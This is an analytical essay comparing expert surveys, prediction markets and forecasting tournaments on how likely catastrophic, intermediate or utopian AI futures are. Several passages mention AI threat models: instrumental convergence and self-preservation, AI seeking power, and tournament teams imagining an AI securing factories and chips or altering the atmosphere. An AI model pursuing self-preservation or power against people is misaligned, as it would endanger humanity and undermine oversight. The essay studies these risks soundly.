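Metaculus' *FAQ* says its questions, unlike opinion polls, are meant to have objectively checkable answers. The five worlds don't fit that standard well, because the choice between Futurama and AI-Dystopia may depend on the values of whoever resolves the question. On Manifold, the stated rule is resolution by opinion.

*Which AI future will we get?* is as much an opinion poll as a prediction market, according to its creator, who plans to use the market's prices as a guide to the answer unless they seem mistaken or manipulated. If no listed world fits, the closest one wins, and an edge case may pay out as a mixture. These rules make the list complete, but fitting every future into a listed category can put some where they don't belong. On the other market, a user asked whether a world war that ended AI development would count as AI-Fizzle. If it did, the intermediate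 share could include futures in which civilisation is ruined.

The market is partly circular because it uses prices to settle the bet. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market that resolves to its own final prices as a bubble without a fundamental value. If everyone expects the market to resolve to 36%, then 36% is a safe price regardless of what actually happens.

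*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a design that is better in theory. People enter the market one at a time, and each makes a single forecast after seeing the earlier ones. The market stops at a random point. The organisers pay the last few participants a flat fee and the rest according to how much their forecast improved on the previous one, judged against the final forecast. Honesty can be the best strategy because the final forecaster has seen the most evidence. The proof requires rational participants who start from the same beliefs and hold independent pieces of evidence. Manifold's traders can return as often as they like, know the closing date in advance and clearly don't share starting beliefs about AI.

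*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) suggests asking teams of accurate forecasters to predict one another's median answers, which gives them feedback in days instead of decades. The paper treats the resulting scores as imperfect measures of accuracy.

### The AI Pathways workshop

In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, held a two-day workshop, AI Pathways, that combined scenarios with forecasts. Its organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, based on how quickly AI takes off, how many actors control it, and whether laboratories and countries cooperate.

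In "The Pause Perdures", society limits AI to roughly GPT-4's level or a little above and gets used to it. In "Gatekeeper", an international body runs a single superintelligent system for the public good and prevents rivals from being built. "Accelerando, Diminuendo" begins with competing companies and broad prosperity, but people hand over more and more decisions until the human population is falling sharply and few have noticed. "Crash on Takeoff" ends in extinction by 2030.

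About 20 experts and professional forecasters took part, with five or six answering each question on average. They forecast policies and events that might lead towards one of the four scenarios, often conditionally, but didn't assign probabilities to the scenarios themselves. For example, they gave a 90% chance that AI agents would improve their own supporting software if governments did not restrict automated access to the models, and a 67% chance if governments did. They put the chance of such restrictions by 2027 at 7%. Metaculus warns that the forecasts have low to moderate resilience, meaning they could easily change.

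The median chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2030 was 2%, and the median chance of a "moderate" AI catastrophe by then was 80%. These two estimates do not fill in a complete distribution, because most moderate catastrophes would leave the world well inside the intermediate category. To qualify as moderate, a disaster had only to prompt a public statement of concern from a head of state or senior minister in one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

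The 2% also doesn't imply a 98% chance of an intermediate future, because the remainder includes utopian outcomes. Extinction by 2030 would kill more than 10% of humanity, so a forecaster who held the median view could give "Crash on Takeoff", one of the workshop's four scenarios, no more than 2%.

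## How AI researchers spread probability from extremely good to extremely bad

AI researchers, who presumably know the technology better than most Metaculus and Manifold users, have also divided 100% among a complete list of outcomes. The list comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed the field in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For the 2023 survey, whose results appeared in a journal in October 2025, Grace and colleagues contacted people who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues. The question about outcomes was answered by 2,704 respondents.

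The question assumes that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point. HLMI means that machines working without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, except tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. The machines only need to be able to do the work, even if no one adopts them. Respondents gave probabilities for five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. The survey's examples were "rapid growth in human flourishing" for an extremely good impact and human extinction for an extremely bad one.

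| Long-run impact of HLMI | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 29% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 5% |
| Total | 100% | 75% |

If the two end categories count as utopian and catastrophic, the mean intermediate share is 29% + 21% + 18% = 68%. Subtracting the medians for the two end categories from 100% would give 85%, which is 17 points too high because medians don't reflect how large the minority's answers are. If "on balance good" also counted as utopian, the intermediate share would fall to 39%.

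The 68% is conditional on HLMI arriving. If HLMI has a 90% chance of ever arriving and worlds without it count as intermediate, the researchers' averages imply an overall intermediate share of about 71%. Part of the 23% assigned to extremely good outcomes may also belong in the intermediate share, since "rapid growth in human flourishing" could describe something like a second industrial revolution, which would be very good but not utopian.

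The total is close to the 63.6% that the Metaculus crowd gave to its three intermediate worlds, although that forecast had a 2050 deadline and didn't assume HLMI. An even split over five options would again put 60% in the middle three. But researchers can't have been drawn to an even split as strongly as the earlier correction implies, because their 9% for "extremely bad" would then be the average of 20% and their real belief, which would have to be −2%.

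### What the average hides

The 68% is the average probability that respondents gave to an intermediate future, not the share of respondents who expect one. The average would be the same if every respondent gave the middle 68%, or if 68% of them were certain of the middle and the rest were certain of an extreme. The actual answers are closer to the first pattern but vary a lot. Grace and colleagues found that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes.

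Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least 5% to an extremely good one. One respondent in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more. The mean probability for an extremely good outcome is more than twice the median, so a minority must be very confident of something close to utopia.

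Surveys that ask only how optimistic people are don't show how much probability they give to intermediate futures. In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, which Grace and colleagues cite, 20% were "extremely optimistic" about where AI will end up, 52% "somewhat optimistic", 15% "somewhat pessimistic" and 2% "extremely pessimistic". The two thirds who chose a "somewhat" option did not necessarily expect an intermediate future. A professor who gave utopia a 60% chance, extinction a 40% chance and anything in between no chance might well choose "somewhat optimistic".

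### What researchers expect a middling future to be like

As a group, the researchers expected technology to speed up enormously after HLMI and still put about two thirds of their probability on outcomes that were neither extremely good nor extremely bad. Slow progress therefore isn't the main reason for that large share. Grace and colleagues put other questions about the period after HLMI to random subsets of about 300 respondents each. The median chance of a dramatic increase in the pace of global technological progress was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty. The median chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

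In the survey, 82% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that at least some of the leading AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69% that some would frequently surprise humans. Of the eleven traits listed, taking actions to attain power was the only one the median respondent gave less than an even chance.

Many of the harms respondents worried about would leave humanity alive and in control. Asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, 79% for the manipulation of public opinion, 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 71% for worsening inequality. These figures measure concern, which could reflect either how likely a scenario seems or how bad it would be, so they can't be used to divide up the 18% for "on balance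 bad", but they suggest what it might include.

### Where the disasters went

Each respondent also received one of three questions about AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The answers make the five-way question's boundary between extremely bad outcomes and the rest seem less reliable.

| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-way question: extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
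| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Grace and colleagues point out that the answers about extinction or disempowerment are close to those for "extremely bad", which suggests that respondents who chose that category mostly had these outcomes in mind. That is a fair reading of the medians, but the means are much further apart. The mean for "extremely bad" should be at least as high as the mean for extinction, because extinction is the question's own example and assuming HLMI should, if anything, make it more likely. Instead, it is between 5 and 10 points lower than the means for extinction or disempowerment.

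Some respondents may have classed a permanent loss of control as merely "on balance bad". Others may have given smaller numbers because the five-way question also required them to assign probability to good outcomes. Wording clearly affects the answers, since loss of control received the highest figures even though it is only one way for AI to cause extinction. If the direct questions measure the risk of catastrophe better, and all the extra probability comes from the intermediate outcomes, the intermediate share falls from 68% to between 58% and 63%.

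### Changes since 2016

The AI Impacts surveys allow the most direct comparison over time, though surveys of AI experts go back at least to 2009, and Müller and Bostrom ran one in 2012 and 2013. The median probability that AI Impacts respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median for "extremely good" fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and remained at 10% in 2023.

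Zhang and colleagues ran a survey in 2019, between these rounds. They contacted 2,652 researchers who had published at two major machine-learning conferences, and 524 took part. The median probabilities, as Grace and colleagues report them, were 20% for extremely good, 27% for on balance good, 16% for neutral, 10% for on balance bad and 2% for extremely bad. These add up to only 75%, so they don't give an intermediate share, but they suggest that the loss of confidence in utopia came after 2019.

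Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, and the proportion of respondents giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The mean for the two extremes combined also fell slightly, so the intermediate share rose a little. Answers to the direct questions on extinction changed little, so they don't support the conclusion that researchers became calmer in the year after ChatGPT came out. The mean for AI causing extinction or disempowerment was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023, and the mean for the loss-of-control version went from 20.5% to 19.4%. The wider range of venues in 2023 doesn't seem to explain the fall in the "extremely bad" mean either, because researchers from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two.

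The same respondents brought their combined forecast for HLMI forward by 13 years. In 2022 the forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of being feasible by 2060, and in 2023 that date was 2047. The median chance they gave to disaster did not visibly change, even though the new forecast left less time to prepare.

More recent surveys show how fast researchers want AI to develop, but the questions differ too much to establish a trend. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. About 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster. Tech Brew (2025) covered a survey in which four in ten AI researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% favoured fast development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in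 which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems.

Researchers' views on the pace of AI development depend on their values and politics as well as their probabilities, so a majority for slowing down doesn't imply that most expect a catastrophe. A researcher who held exactly the 2023 averages (23% on an extremely good outcome, 68% on the middle and 9% on an extremely bad outcome) could reasonably want to slow down, because 9% is a very high chance of something like extinction. Another researcher with the same probabilities might want to speed up, to reach the extremely good outcome sooner or to avoid losing a race.

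### Who answers the questions

Only 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part, which Grace and colleagues consider typical for a large expert survey. In a review of 199 surveys, the median response rate was 26%, but surveys sent to more than 20,000 people can expect about 10%. Grace and colleagues also checked for participation bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes bias by traits such as career stage or region less of a concern, but it can't rule out that people worried about AI were more likely to respond.

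Some sceptics did decline to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the AI researcher Thomas Dietterich refused the 2023 survey because of how it framed the questions. One refusal is little evidence about the rest of the 85% who didn't answer. For the mean chance of an extremely bad outcome to be 5% among everyone contacted, instead of the 9% among respondents, those who didn't answer would need to average about 4.3%, less than half the respondents' figure, which is a large difference but not an absurd one.

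Selection bias is a far bigger problem in a survey taken before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in AI safety and existential risk research. In February 2026, 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

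AI researchers' answers to the most similar question, about extinction or disempowerment within 100 years, had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. The summit's median was five times as high, even though the summit question had a deadline about 25 years closer. The results are harder to compare because the summit question didn't mention AI, so it also covered nuclear war and pandemics, and because the researchers answered more than two years earlier, when AI was much weaker.

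Attendees also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no present-day humans were around. Some of the 34% may therefore cover futures that another attendee would have called intermediate or even good.

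Because there are only two categories, the mean leaves 66% for intermediate and utopian futures together. If attendees split that 66% in the same proportion as the AI researchers did, they would give intermediate futures about 49%. The true figure could easily be lower, because half of the attendees thought AI able to automate more than 90% of jobs was at least as likely as not to exist by 2033, and people who expect such rapid change may assign higher probabilities to both utopia and disaster.

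When the organisers published the results, one critic objected that they had invited people partly for agreeing with a particular set of ideas, given them memos by prominent members of that circle, polled them, and presented the results as what leaders in the field think. Another commenter said the selection also affects forecasts of when AGI will arrive, because people who think it is far off have less reason to work on AI safety. A third said such a meeting might miss whole schools of thought, including campaigners for a pause and academic machine-learning researchers.

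An organiser accepted that the attendees were a selected group, as one would expect at an event about existential risk, and the results were published with a warning that the sample probably leaned towards people already convinced of the danger. The organiser disputed the influence of the memos. Attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, and many people had probably filled in the survey before reading them.

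That reply deals fairly well with the memos, but they mattered most for separate questions about where to spend money and effort. It doesn't resolve the main doubt about the 25% median, which concerns who was invited. The survey is better evidence of how much specialists in existential risk disagree than of how likely a catastrophe is. Even in a group chosen for its concern, a quarter of the answers were 14% or lower.

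### Why experts disagree

Knowledge of the arguments may explain part of the gap between the two groups. In a 2025 survey of AI experts, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. This idea, one of the basic ones behind the fear of AI takeover, is that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final aims. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Grace and colleagues similarly found that respondents who had thought more about the subject gave higher estimates of extinction risk.

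The well-read group may be more worried because the arguments are good and persuade people who learn them. In that case, the 9% mean would be too low, because most AI researchers haven't studied the question. But worry could also lead people to read more. Someone who finds AI takeover implausible at first is unlikely to spend months reading about it, so the well-read group would be more worried even if the arguments persuaded nobody.

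Many AI researchers would say that the people worried about AI are the ones who lack knowledge. Grace and colleagues asked 671 researchers how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Each camp therefore has some reason to think the other lacks relevant knowledge, either of how AI systems work or of the arguments about where they might lead. A fairer test would have sceptics study the arguments alongside worried people and record whether the sceptics' estimates change.

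## What a forecasting tournament found about AI catastrophe and extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament came close to being that test. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast threats to humanity, argue about them in mixed teams and revise their forecasts. In the recruitment call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers said they wanted explanations that would move others' views in the right direction. Few participants changed their views much. The AI risk forecasts cover only catastrophic outcomes.

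### How the tournament worked

Participants first made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could change their forecasts after talking. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. In the fourth, every team read the forecasts and arguments of other teams. Participants wrote down their reasons throughout, producing more than five million words. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's pandemic forecasts, reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

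Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described how participants were paid in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash. The organisers also set money aside to reward accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030. For the long-run questions, they paid participants for predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say.

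The headline medians are participants' own beliefs, which they were not rewarded for reporting. The lack of incentive may have made the forecasts slightly less accurate. Karger described an experiment in which 1,500 members of the public answered short-run questions, and those with no incentive did worse than those paid for accuracy or for matching superforecasters. The tournament's participants had volunteered for four months of forecasting, so they probably needed less encouragement than the public.

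The organisers defined an AI catastrophe as a 10% death toll within five years, and extinction as any fall in the human population below 5,000. They spent about six months on definitions because earlier estimates of AI risk had covered outcomes ranging from annoyance to extinction.

Karger calls the experts a convenience sample, meaning they weren't chosen at random from their fields. About 500 people applied, and research assistants checked their backgrounds. Only about 30 AI experts answered the AI questions. About 42% of all the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Selection may also have affected the superforecaster group, since three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they didn't think the risks were real.

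### The forecasts for 2100

Hadshar gives the final median forecasts for AI and nuclear weapons, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gives the totals for all causes. Forecasts for 2030 and 2050 were much lower.

| Group and cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Difference | Difference as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 1.75 points | 82% |
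| AI experts, AI | 12% | 3% | 9 points | 75% |
| Superforecasters, nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 3.9 points | 98% |
| Superforecasters, all causes | 9% | 1% | 8 points | 89% |
| Experts of all kinds, all causes | 20% | 6% | 14 points | 70% |

The AI experts gave AI catastrophe almost six times the probability that the superforecasters did, and AI extinction eight times. The superforecasters considered nuclear weapons nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but a fifth as likely to kill nearly everyone.

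The experts were no more pessimistic than the other group about extinction from causes outside human activity, such as asteroid impacts. Both groups put the chance at about 0.004%. Forecasters can use geological and astronomical records to estimate roughly how often such events happen, but they have nothing comparable for AI.

People also find very small probabilities hard to express, and how a question is asked can change their answers enormously. In a separate survey for the same project, several hundred members of the public gave AI extinction by 2100 a median probability of 2%, between the estimates of the two tournament groups. When the researchers showed the same people the known probabilities of some rare events and asked again, the median fell to one in 30 million. Some of that fall seems artificial, because when the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several respondents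 chose the lowest number still on it.

Nobody had tried this on the superforecasters or experts when Karger described it in 2024. An employee of the institute, commenting on the announcement, expected a smaller effect on people who were used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject. A reader replied that their estimates could fall by much less than the public's and still fall by a factor of a thousand. Such a drop would matter greatly to anyone weighing the cost of preventing extinction, but it would hardly change the intermediate share, because even cutting the experts' extinction figure from 3% to zero would add at most three percentage points.

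### Mass death with survivors

Both groups put most of their probability of an AI catastrophe on worlds where more than a tenth of people die but humanity survives. Extinction by 2100 would also count as a catastrophe, since the population would have to shrink by an average of about 60% every five years to fall from eight billion to 5,000 in 78 years. A single forecaster's probability of a catastrophe that humanity survives is therefore their probability of catastrophe minus their probability of extinction. The group figures in the table are approximate because they subtract one median from another.

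This category ranges from about 800 million deaths to a world with a few thousand survivors. The forecasts don't show which part of that range people had in mind.

In the written arguments Hadshar collected, forecasters seem to have distinguished catastrophe from extinction mainly on practical grounds. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted tribes may include ten thousand people, so either group alone would keep humanity above the extinction threshold. Another team compared isolated villagers to raccoons, arguing that an AI would have no reason to hunt down either because they pose no threat to it. Others expected the world's armed forces to fight back while an AI was still trying to secure its factories and chips.

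These are good arguments against extinction by deliberate killing, but they are weaker against extinction as a side effect. One team imagined an AI that removed oxygen from the air to stop metal corroding, and another imagined an AI that cooled the planet to suit its computers. Living in a remote place would not protect anyone from either. The remoteness argument also doesn't apply to the billions of people who live in or near cities, which is one reason to expect a large gap between the forecasts for catastrophe and extinction.

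If only extinction counts as catastrophic, worlds where AI kills at least 10% of people without causing extinction are intermediate. Under that definition, the superforecasters put the probability of catastrophe at 0.38% and the AI experts put it at 3%. The intermediate category then includes both worlds where a billion people have died and worlds where AI has only fallen short of investors' expectations, which is a good reason not to treat "intermediate" as a synonym for "tolerable". If a 10% death toll is enough to count as catastrophic, the probabilities rise to 2.13% and 12%.

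If the boundary is existential catastrophe, only worlds where humanity recovers and keeps control count as intermediate, and the forecasts don't show how likely those worlds are.

The organisers didn't ask about existential catastrophe, despite the tournament's name. An estimate for it need not lie between those for catastrophe and extinction, although one reader of Hadshar's summary assumed it would. A forecaster who thought AI likely to take permanent control without mass death could put existential catastrophe well above 12%.

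### What the other 88% to 98% contains

The median forecasts imply that the probability of no AI catastrophe by 2100 is about 98% for the superforecasters and 88% for the AI experts. The organisers did not ask participants to divide that probability among stagnation, ordinary progress and utopia. The probability also covers bloodless AI takeovers, lasting dictatorships that depend on AI, and nuclear wars in which AI played no part. Another reader wanted future tournaments to ask about authoritarian takeover, a lasting dystopia and permanent loss of control for roughly this reason.

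The non-catastrophic outcomes could also include large AI disasters, provided they kill no more than 10% of humanity in five years. The pandemic forecasts suggest how much this threshold can matter. Clancy reports in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* that the superforecasters gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. In a survey after the tournament, their median forecast for a death toll above 10% was 0.8%. If AI disasters followed a similar pattern, forecasters would consider one that killed 1% to 10% of humanity several times as likely as one that killed more. The pattern might differ for AI, because an AI able to kill 100 million people may be more likely than a virus to go on to kill many more.

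The superforecasters seem to have expected very capable AI and, in nearly all cases, no catastrophe from it. Karger's figures, reported by Rodriguez and Harris, put AI with a long list of advanced abilities at 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the AI experts. Both dates leave at least forty years before 2100, so most of the superforecasters probably didn't have stagnation in mind.

The tournament's nearest proxy for utopia was a question about economic growth. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Such growth would not guarantee utopia, since the gains could go to a few people or come just before a disaster. But if utopia requires at least one such year, and catastrophe means a 10% death toll, subtracting each group's median probabilities of such growth and of catastrophe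 from 100% leaves at least about 95% for intermediate futures among the superforecasters and at least 63% among the AI experts.

Those figures are very rough because they combine separate medians, and someone who thinks people could flourish enormously without rapid growth would reject the first assumption. They suggest that the experts' intermediate share could range from under two thirds to nearly 88%, depending on how much fast growth they considered utopian.

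When a survey after the tournament told participants to assume AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. Much of the rise could come from a change in the question's wording rather than from the assumption about AGI. The new question, as Hadshar quotes it, was about human extinction in general, while the earlier one was about extinction caused by AI. The tournament medians for extinction from all causes, with no assumption about AGI, were also 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts of all kinds.

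### Why months of argument changed so little

Before any discussion, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. The final medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

Even that movement may not have come from persuasion. Karger thought the news during those months, including more attention to AI safety, might have reassured the experts. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who remained may also have differed from the original group. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views.

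In their written arguments, worried forecasters pointed to recent progress that had beaten expectations, and sceptics replied that enthusiasts had been predicting AGI too early for decades. Sceptics also expected people to keep AI away from nuclear weapons and other critical systems. The worried forecasters answered that armies want faster decisions and companies want lower costs, so both would hand over control anyway. Each of these positions is reasonable, and neither side could point to a past case similar enough to settle the disagreement.

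In some exchanges, Karger recalled, experts based their forecasts on the philosopher Toby Ord's published estimates, and superforecasters dismissed those estimates as one man's opinion. He considered other conversations excellent, but compared a few to two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand.

Several participants blamed the format. They debated in comment threads, often with strangers with anonymous usernames, and some waited more than a week for a reply. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions and that discussion had become much less useful after a couple of weeks. McCluskey's main success was with someone who doubted that AI could understand causality. McCluskey cited existing work that made the problem look solvable, but the person probably had other doubts that the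 two never got around to discussing.

The tournament's format surely made it harder for the two sides to converge, but it probably isn't the main reason they converged so little. They also barely converged in a smaller debate the institute later held entirely on AI risk.

Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, especially when they won't soon be proved wrong. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. The first finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who sincerely believes that AI will become dangerous only after decades of progress would make the same pattern of forecasts. The second is harder to explain that way, but it could mean that worried people mostly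 talk to each other.

A broader difference in outlook may also have contributed. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave high estimates for AI risk tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons as well. They may see civilisation as fragile, while others expect governments and ordinary people to cope with most threats. A few paragraphs about AI would hardly change that belief. The correlation could also have a more direct cause. Karger pointed out that someone who expects AI to help people build bioweapons has good reason to worry about both AI and pandemics.

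The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the medians were 1.82% for AI catastrophe and 0.088% for AI extinction. Among the top fifth of experts, only five people, they were 3% and 0.24%. Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting one another, which could reflect a small community whose members know each other's opinions. The lower estimates therefore don't necessarily show that more perceptive forecasters were less worried. The early results don't settle the dispute either, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

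The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The institute contacted a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and most kept their forecasts the same.

The two groups agreed more about priorities than about probabilities. In surveys before and after the tournament, both gave AI the largest share when dividing an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers to reduce existential risk. The superforecasters favored AI even though they thought nuclear weapons were more likely to cause a catastrophe, possibly because they believed work on AI risk was underfunded.

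## What a standing expert panel and AI forecasters expect

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected its forecasts once, before ChatGPT came out, and focused mainly on threats to humanity. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a broader project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people about AI every month. Its questions cover benefits as well as harms, so the answers give a fuller picture of the futures between catastrophe and utopia.

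### Who is on the panel

The panel began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) sought prominent experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, so the panel is not a random sample of any profession. It covers more fields than the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers.

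Murphy and colleagues found that experts' forecasts differed little by profession, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. This is surprising because economists have a reputation for doubting fast AI progress, and employees of AI companies for expecting it. Individual experts disagreed much more. A quarter of them expected drugs discovered by AI to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%. Across all the questions that let experts express uncertainty, about half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

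### Three scenarios for 2030

The institute often asks panellists what would happen under one of three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software work | AI can do about half of the jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours | AI can do almost all jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
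| Science | Breakthroughs come almost entirely from human-run labs | Automated labs with human assistants make fast but incremental advances | AI compresses years of research into days, weeks or months |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that publishers would accept with normal editing | Novels good enough for a major prize |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load the dishwasher in some homes, more slowly than most people | Do the same chores in any American home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world, fix the plumbing, and outpace most people |

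The descriptions cover what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. A system counts only if it does the task about as reliably as a professional did in 2025 and costs no more than that professional's pay for the same amount of time.

Even the slow-progress scenario is far from stagnation. Some critics thought it was too ambitious to be the lowest option, while some panellists thought AI had already reached it. Both views are understandable because some parts of the scenario can come true years before others. By February 2026, leading models could complete about half of the software tasks in METR's tests that take a person 12 hours. If freelance jobs are about as hard as those tests, this already exceeds the scenario's standard for software, but the tests don't measure whether a robot can load a dishwasher.

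Panellists pick the scenario that fits best overall, so a world in which AI stopped improving in 2025 would also count as slow. Because the scenarios describe only capability, any of them could lead to a catastrophic, intermediate or utopian future.

### What the 23% and 28% measure

The survey asked experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for AI progress. The mean forecasts were 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, which left 49% for the moderate scenario. In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported the first two figures as the chances the average expert gave those scenarios, although the survey hadn't asked for chances. The institute plans to put the question to the panel in December 2030 and compare the result with the forecasts.

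A predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that she will win the election. Similarly, a panellist could be sure that progress will be moderate and still answer 23% for "rapid", because she expects 23% of her colleagues to judge the same progress to be rapid.

The two numbers can differ even for a panellist who trusts her colleagues' judgement. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, she still expects 10% to choose it. Her average expectation for the share of votes is:

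0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

That, not the 20% she believes, is her best answer if the penalty grows with the square of the error. If the penalty grows in proportion to the error, her best answer is 10%, the share she expects in the more likely case.

Critics pointed this out soon after publication, and the institute corrected the report. In the new wording, the average expert expects 23% of the panel to say that AI most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The institute also accepted an earlier criticism that it should have described each scenario as the best match of the three, not as something that would happen exactly as written.

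One of the institute's researchers defended asking about the panel's vote on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. A direct question about the scenarios would then have no agreed answer, but the vote gives the institute a result it can use to reward accurate forecasts. That is a good reason to ask about the vote, but not to leave out the direct question, and one critic suggested asking both.

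Some panellists probably gave their own probabilities anyway, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. Nobody knows how many others did the same, so the 23% can't be converted into a probability, but it does set a rough upper limit. If at least half of the panel would recognise rapid progress when it came, an average predicted share of 23% means the average probability of rapid progress was at most 46%.

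### AI's importance by 2040

In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the panel also forecast how important AI will be by the end of 2040. Panellists used the Technological Richter Scale, on which the writer Nate Silver ranks technologies from 1 to 10 by their impact on society. Like the earthquake scale, it is roughly logarithmic. The survey offered only levels 5 to 10, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average probabilities for the top three. The first row below is the remaining probability, which covers levels 5 to 7.

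| Level | Comparable technologies | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | A leading brand of windscreen wipers; the video recorder; credit cards and social media | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8 | Electricity; cars | 35% | 34% |
| 9 | Agriculture; the wheel; the Industrial Revolution | 24% | 23% |
| 10 | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

The two groups gave almost the same answers, unlike in the tournament, where AI experts and superforecasters were far apart on catastrophe. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose over nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Still, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

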